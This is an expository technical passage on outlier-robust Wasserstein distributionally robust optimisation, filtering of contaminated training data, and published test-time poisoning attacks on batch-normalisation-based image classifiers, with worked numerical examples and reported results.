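### Why a few outliers spoil a Wasserstein ball

The $W_1$ distance measures average movement, so moving one training example very far costs as much as moving many examples a little. The *total variation distance* ignores how far probability moves and measures only the smallest fraction of it that has to change. The two distances rank changes to a set of 1,000 examples very differently:

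| Change to the training set | $W_1$ distance | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| One example moves 1,000 units | 1 | 0.001 |
| One example moves 1,000,000 units | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Every example moves 1 unit in the same direction | 1 | 1 |

A budget on the second distance gives *total variation contamination*, in which the attacker can replace a limited fraction of the data with anything, much as under malicious noise. This budget suits outliers but not small changes to every example, because the developer would have to set it to 1 to allow them, and a budget of 1 permits any dataset.

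The size of a Wasserstein ball matters because the developer has to guard against everything inside it. In the earlier regression example, with Gaussian data, true coefficients of length 2 and the absolute loss, the worst-case risk at $W_1$ radius $\varepsilon$ is the average loss plus $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$. Once $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.71, the model with the lowest worst-case risk has $\theta = 0$, so it ignores its inputs. Moving just one example in a thousand by 1,000 units requires a radius of 1. If the developer could identify that example, deleting it would remove only a thousandth of the data.

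### Two budgets in one uncertainty set

In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023), the attacker first moves the clean distribution $P$ to some $P'$ within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$, then replaces a fraction $\eta$ of $P'$ to produce the training distribution $\hat P$. (The paper writes $\rho$ for the radius and $\varepsilon$ for the fraction.) The developer sees only $\hat P$ but wants a low loss on $P$.

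To describe what $P$ could be, they use a Wasserstein distance that forgives outliers:

$$W_p^{\eta}(\hat P, Q) = \inf_{P':\ \|P'-\hat P\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\eta} W_p(P', Q).$$

In effect, this removes the fraction $\eta$ of probability that adds most to the transport distance and measures the distance for the rest. For the training set with one outlier and $\eta = 0.001$, the distance to the clean data is zero, however far away the outlier is.

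The developer then minimises the worst expected loss over the set

$$\{Q\in\mathcal G:\ W_p^{\eta}(\hat P,Q)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The class $\mathcal G$ contains the distributions that the developer considers possible for clean data. Without it, $Q$ could place a fraction $\eta$ of its probability arbitrarily far away without penalty. Nietert and colleagues mainly study distributions whose variance is at most 1 in every direction.

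Suppose the best model's loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For $p = 1$, the trained model's risk on clean data then exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most

$$L\Big(\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\eta} + 2\tau(2\eta)\Big).$$

The first term covers the Wasserstein movement. In the second, $\tau(2\eta)$ is the largest $W_1$ distance any distribution in $\mathcal G$ can move when we delete a fraction $2\eta$ of its probability and rescale the rest. This term is there because the attacker can make two clean distributions look identical if they differ in only a fraction $2\eta$ of their probability.

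With variance at most 1 in every direction, the bound is $L(\varepsilon + \sqrt{d\eta})$ up to a constant factor, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. If the attacker replaces 1% of the data, the second term in the parentheses is 1 in 100 dimensions and 10 in 10,000 dimensions. For distributions with tails as light as a Gaussian's, these figures fall to about 0.1 and 1. Nietert and colleagues prove that, under the variance assumption, no method can guarantee a better rate for every family of losses with slope at most $L$.

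The researchers tested the outlier-robust method on linear regression with nine inputs and 10 to 100 training examples. The attacker shifted every label by 0.1 and turned 10% of the examples into large outliers. The method had low excess risk when the developer assumed a corrupted fraction at least as large as the true one. The experiment favoured the new method because the researchers chose outliers that, as they grow, can do unlimited damage to ordinary Wasserstein training.

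### Does the combined set protect against training outliers?

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that this formulation can fail to protect against outliers in the training data. They consider the case where the Wasserstein radius is zero and the developer assumes nothing about the clean distribution. In the version that Nietert and colleagues solve in practice, the worst case is the average loss over the fraction $1-\eta$ of training examples with the highest losses, which finance researchers call the conditional value at risk. Robust statistics usually does the opposite and gives less weight to extreme examples.

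Suppose 95 clean examples each have a loss of 1, five outliers each have a loss of 100, and $\eta$ is 5%. The ordinary average is 5.95. The worst case drops five clean examples and keeps all the outliers, for an average of 6.21. A method that ignored the outliers would give an average of 1.

The calculation is correct but leaves out $\mathcal G$. Li and colleagues describe assumptions of this kind as an aid to computation, but the original definition includes $\mathcal G$ and the risk bound depends on it. Suppose the clean examples in this case are all 10 units from the centre of the data and the outliers are 50 units away. If the developer requires the average squared distance from the centre to be at most 100, this rules out every distribution that gives the outliers any weight, and the worst case is 1.

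The objection still matters in practice because a developer rarely knows the right limit. If the developer allows an average squared distance of 200, the outliers can receive 4.2% of the weight and the worst case rises to 5.1, almost as high as with no assumption. Very distant outliers are less of a problem, since even a small weight on them would exceed the limit.

Li and colleagues also point out that, without $\mathcal G$, the formulation can't be used to estimate even a mean. With squared distance as the loss and $p$ below 2, the worst case is infinite for every estimate, so the developer has no reason to prefer one over another. Limiting the average squared distance makes the worst case finite. But the bound above doesn't cover squared losses, and under the variance assumption, the corresponding bound for $p = 2$ doesn't shrink as $\eta$ approaches zero.

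### Treating the two stages separately

Li and colleagues instead propose a model that treats the two attacks separately. The attacker replaces a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples after seeing all of them. The test distribution can then be any distribution within $W_1$ distance $\varepsilon$ of the *clean* distribution.

They study models that make a linear prediction $w^\top x$ and have a convex loss that changes by at most $\zeta$ per unit of the prediction. For common losses of this type, such as the absolute loss and the logistic loss, the worst-case risk with Euclidean distance is exactly

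$$R(w) + \varepsilon\zeta\|w\|_2.$$

The second term is the whole effect of the test-time shift, and the developer can calculate it without any data. The remaining task is to minimise the clean risk $R(w)$ using corrupted examples.

Each training step needs a weighted average of the clean inputs. Outliers could distort an ordinary average, so the algorithm uses a robust one. The algorithm finds the direction in which the inputs vary most, reduces the weight of the inputs farthest out in that direction, and repeats until it has removed enough weight.

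The resulting model's worst-case risk exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\sigma\zeta\sqrt{\eta}\,\|w^*\|_2,$$

where $w^*$ is the best model and $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the inputs in every direction. The number of dimensions affects how many examples the developer needs, but not the error that remains. For $\eta = 1\%$, $\sigma = \zeta = 1$ and $\|w^*\|_2 = 2$, the expression equals 0.2. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so the actual error could be several times larger.

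The guarantee doesn't cover deep networks, squared losses or $W_2$ shifts. It also assumes the attacker leaves the rest of the training data unchanged, whereas Nietert and colleagues allow small changes to every example.

DORO (2021), an earlier method, is also designed to handle both outliers and shifts, but it only covers shifts that reweight the training examples, as in a KL ball. According to Li and colleagues, DORO aims to find the subset containing a fraction $1-\eta$ of the data on which the worst-case risk is lowest. In practice, it discards the highest-loss examples in each batch and trains on the rest. Its guarantee requires the loss values to have bounded moments, and nobody has proved that the practical algorithm finds the solution the guarantee describes.

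Li and colleagues give an example in which discarding points with high loss makes the estimate worse. The task is to estimate the mean of a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, which is zero. The attacker places 10% of the data at a single point 100 units from the origin. Clean points are also about 100 units from the origin, so a cutoff on distance doesn't catch the outliers.

The ordinary average is 10 units from the origin, in the direction of the outliers. The outliers' squared distance from this average is 8,100, compared with about 10,100 for a typical clean point. DORO therefore discards clean points and keeps every outlier, which moves the estimate to about 11.1 units from the origin. The robust average avoids this mistake because it is computed using the direction of greatest variance, along which the outliers are 100 units from the origin and clean points are rarely more than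 3.

The dispute is also about dimension. Nietert and colleagues prove that the $d$ in their error term $\sqrt{d\eta}$ can be replaced by the number of linear features that the best model's loss depends on. In linear regression this number is one, so both approaches have an error that grows as $\sqrt\eta$. They differ more in how much data they need. The general analysis by Nietert and colleagues has to allow for sampling error that shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ with $n$ examples, while Li and colleagues need a number of examples roughly proportional to $d/\eta$. For linear models with many inputs, the separate treatment therefore has the stronger guarantee. The combined set is more useful when an attacker may also have changed every training example slightly.

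### Filtering before training

A developer could also remove the outliers first and then use any training method. *Wasserstein Filtering* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2026) discards a chosen fraction of the examples so that the remaining ones are as far as possible, in $W_1$ distance, from the full dataset. This removes outliers because dropping a distant point changes a distribution more than dropping an ordinary one. For example, if nine numbers lie between 0 and 1 and a tenth is 100, dropping the tenth moves the distribution by about 10, while dropping any other number moves it by about 1.

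Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so Xu and colleagues propose three approximations. The simplest scores each example by the effect of removing it alone, and can miss a cluster of outliers because removing only one of them changes little. The other two adjust the weights of all the examples together.

The filtered data are provably close to the clean distribution, with an error proportional to $\sqrt{d\eta}$ for data of limited variance. However, the proof requires each corrupted example to be either near a clean example that it could replace or so far away that the best subset excludes it. The second condition comes close to assuming that the filter works on distant outliers. Under total variation contamination, an attacker who knows the filter can look for poison that meets neither condition. Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't rule out clean-label poison aimed at one prediction.

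### Models that learn from test inputs

All these methods assume that training ends before testing begins. In *test-time adaptation*, a deployed model receives unlabelled test inputs, adjusts itself to them, and then predicts their labels. Developers use this to cope with natural shifts, such as fog or a new camera, where it often improves accuracy. But it also lets one user's input affect another user's prediction.

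The effect is easiest to see in batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A fixed model uses the mean and standard deviation from the training data, while many adaptation methods recalculate them from each test batch. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across 190 clean inputs, and an attacker adds ten inputs with a value of 20. The batch then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. A clean input with a value of 0.5 becomes $(0.5-1)/4.5 = -0.11$, so the feature changes sign even though the attacker did not alter that input.

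Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) turned this into an attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. The attacker wants the model to give one unaltered image in the batch a chosen wrong label. Like training-time poisoning, this is a two-level problem, which the researchers simplified by considering only the change in the batch statistics. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which adaptation method the developer uses.

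They tested six adaptation methods on corrupted photographs, in batches of 200. The attacker knew the model's parameters and could see the other images in the batch. The malicious images could contain any valid pixel values. The table gives the range of success rates across the six methods:

| Test set | 10 malicious images | 20 malicious images | 40 malicious images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23–26% | 46–55% | 83–93% |
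| CIFAR-100-C | 26–47% | 72–94% | about 100% |
| ImageNet-C | 93–99% | 100% | – |

In another version of the attack, the attacker tried to cause as many errors as possible. On ImageNet-C, with 20 malicious images per batch, this raised the error rate on benign images from 43–48% to 70–79% for the three methods in the paper's main results.

The targeted attack still succeeded nearly every time on ImageNet-C with 32 malicious images, even when they were limited to changes of 8/255. Wu and colleagues found that adversarially trained models resisted small numbers of malicious images much better, but 32 images still produced a success rate above 70%. Mixing the batch statistics with those from training also helped but did not fully solve the problem.

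These success rates depend on the attacker seeing other people's inputs. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) studies a much weaker attacker, who can submit inputs but sees neither the model's parameters nor its answers. This attacker prepares malicious images on a substitute model trained on similar data. Some of the adaptation methods in the study keep their adjustments from one input to the next, so a malicious input can also affect later users.

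Against one such method, ten malicious images reduced accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. When malicious images made up a tenth of the input stream, accuracy fell by only 6.13 percentage points, perhaps because the honest inputs kept undoing the damage. Cong and colleagues tried four defences, including adversarial training, and none was effective. Their attack only lowers general accuracy, so the study doesn't show that someone with so little access could make the model give a particular wrong answer.

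Earlier targeted attacks can also be easy to notice, because they often push similar inputs from honest users towards the same wrong label. A developer may see the sudden rise in that label even without knowing the correct answers. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) presents an attack that affects only inputs with a chosen trigger, such as a patch on an object. It succeeded about 90% of the time and kept the overall mix of predicted labels close to normal. The attacker knows the original model, which may be public, but not the adaptation method or anyone else's inputs. The attack resembles a backdoor, except that the attacker never touches the original training data. However, the attacker's inputs have to be in the same batch as the victim's.

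A developer can prevent this influence between users by adapting the model to each input separately and then discarding the adjustment. Wu and colleagues note that methods which do this usually perform worse than those that adapt to a whole batch.
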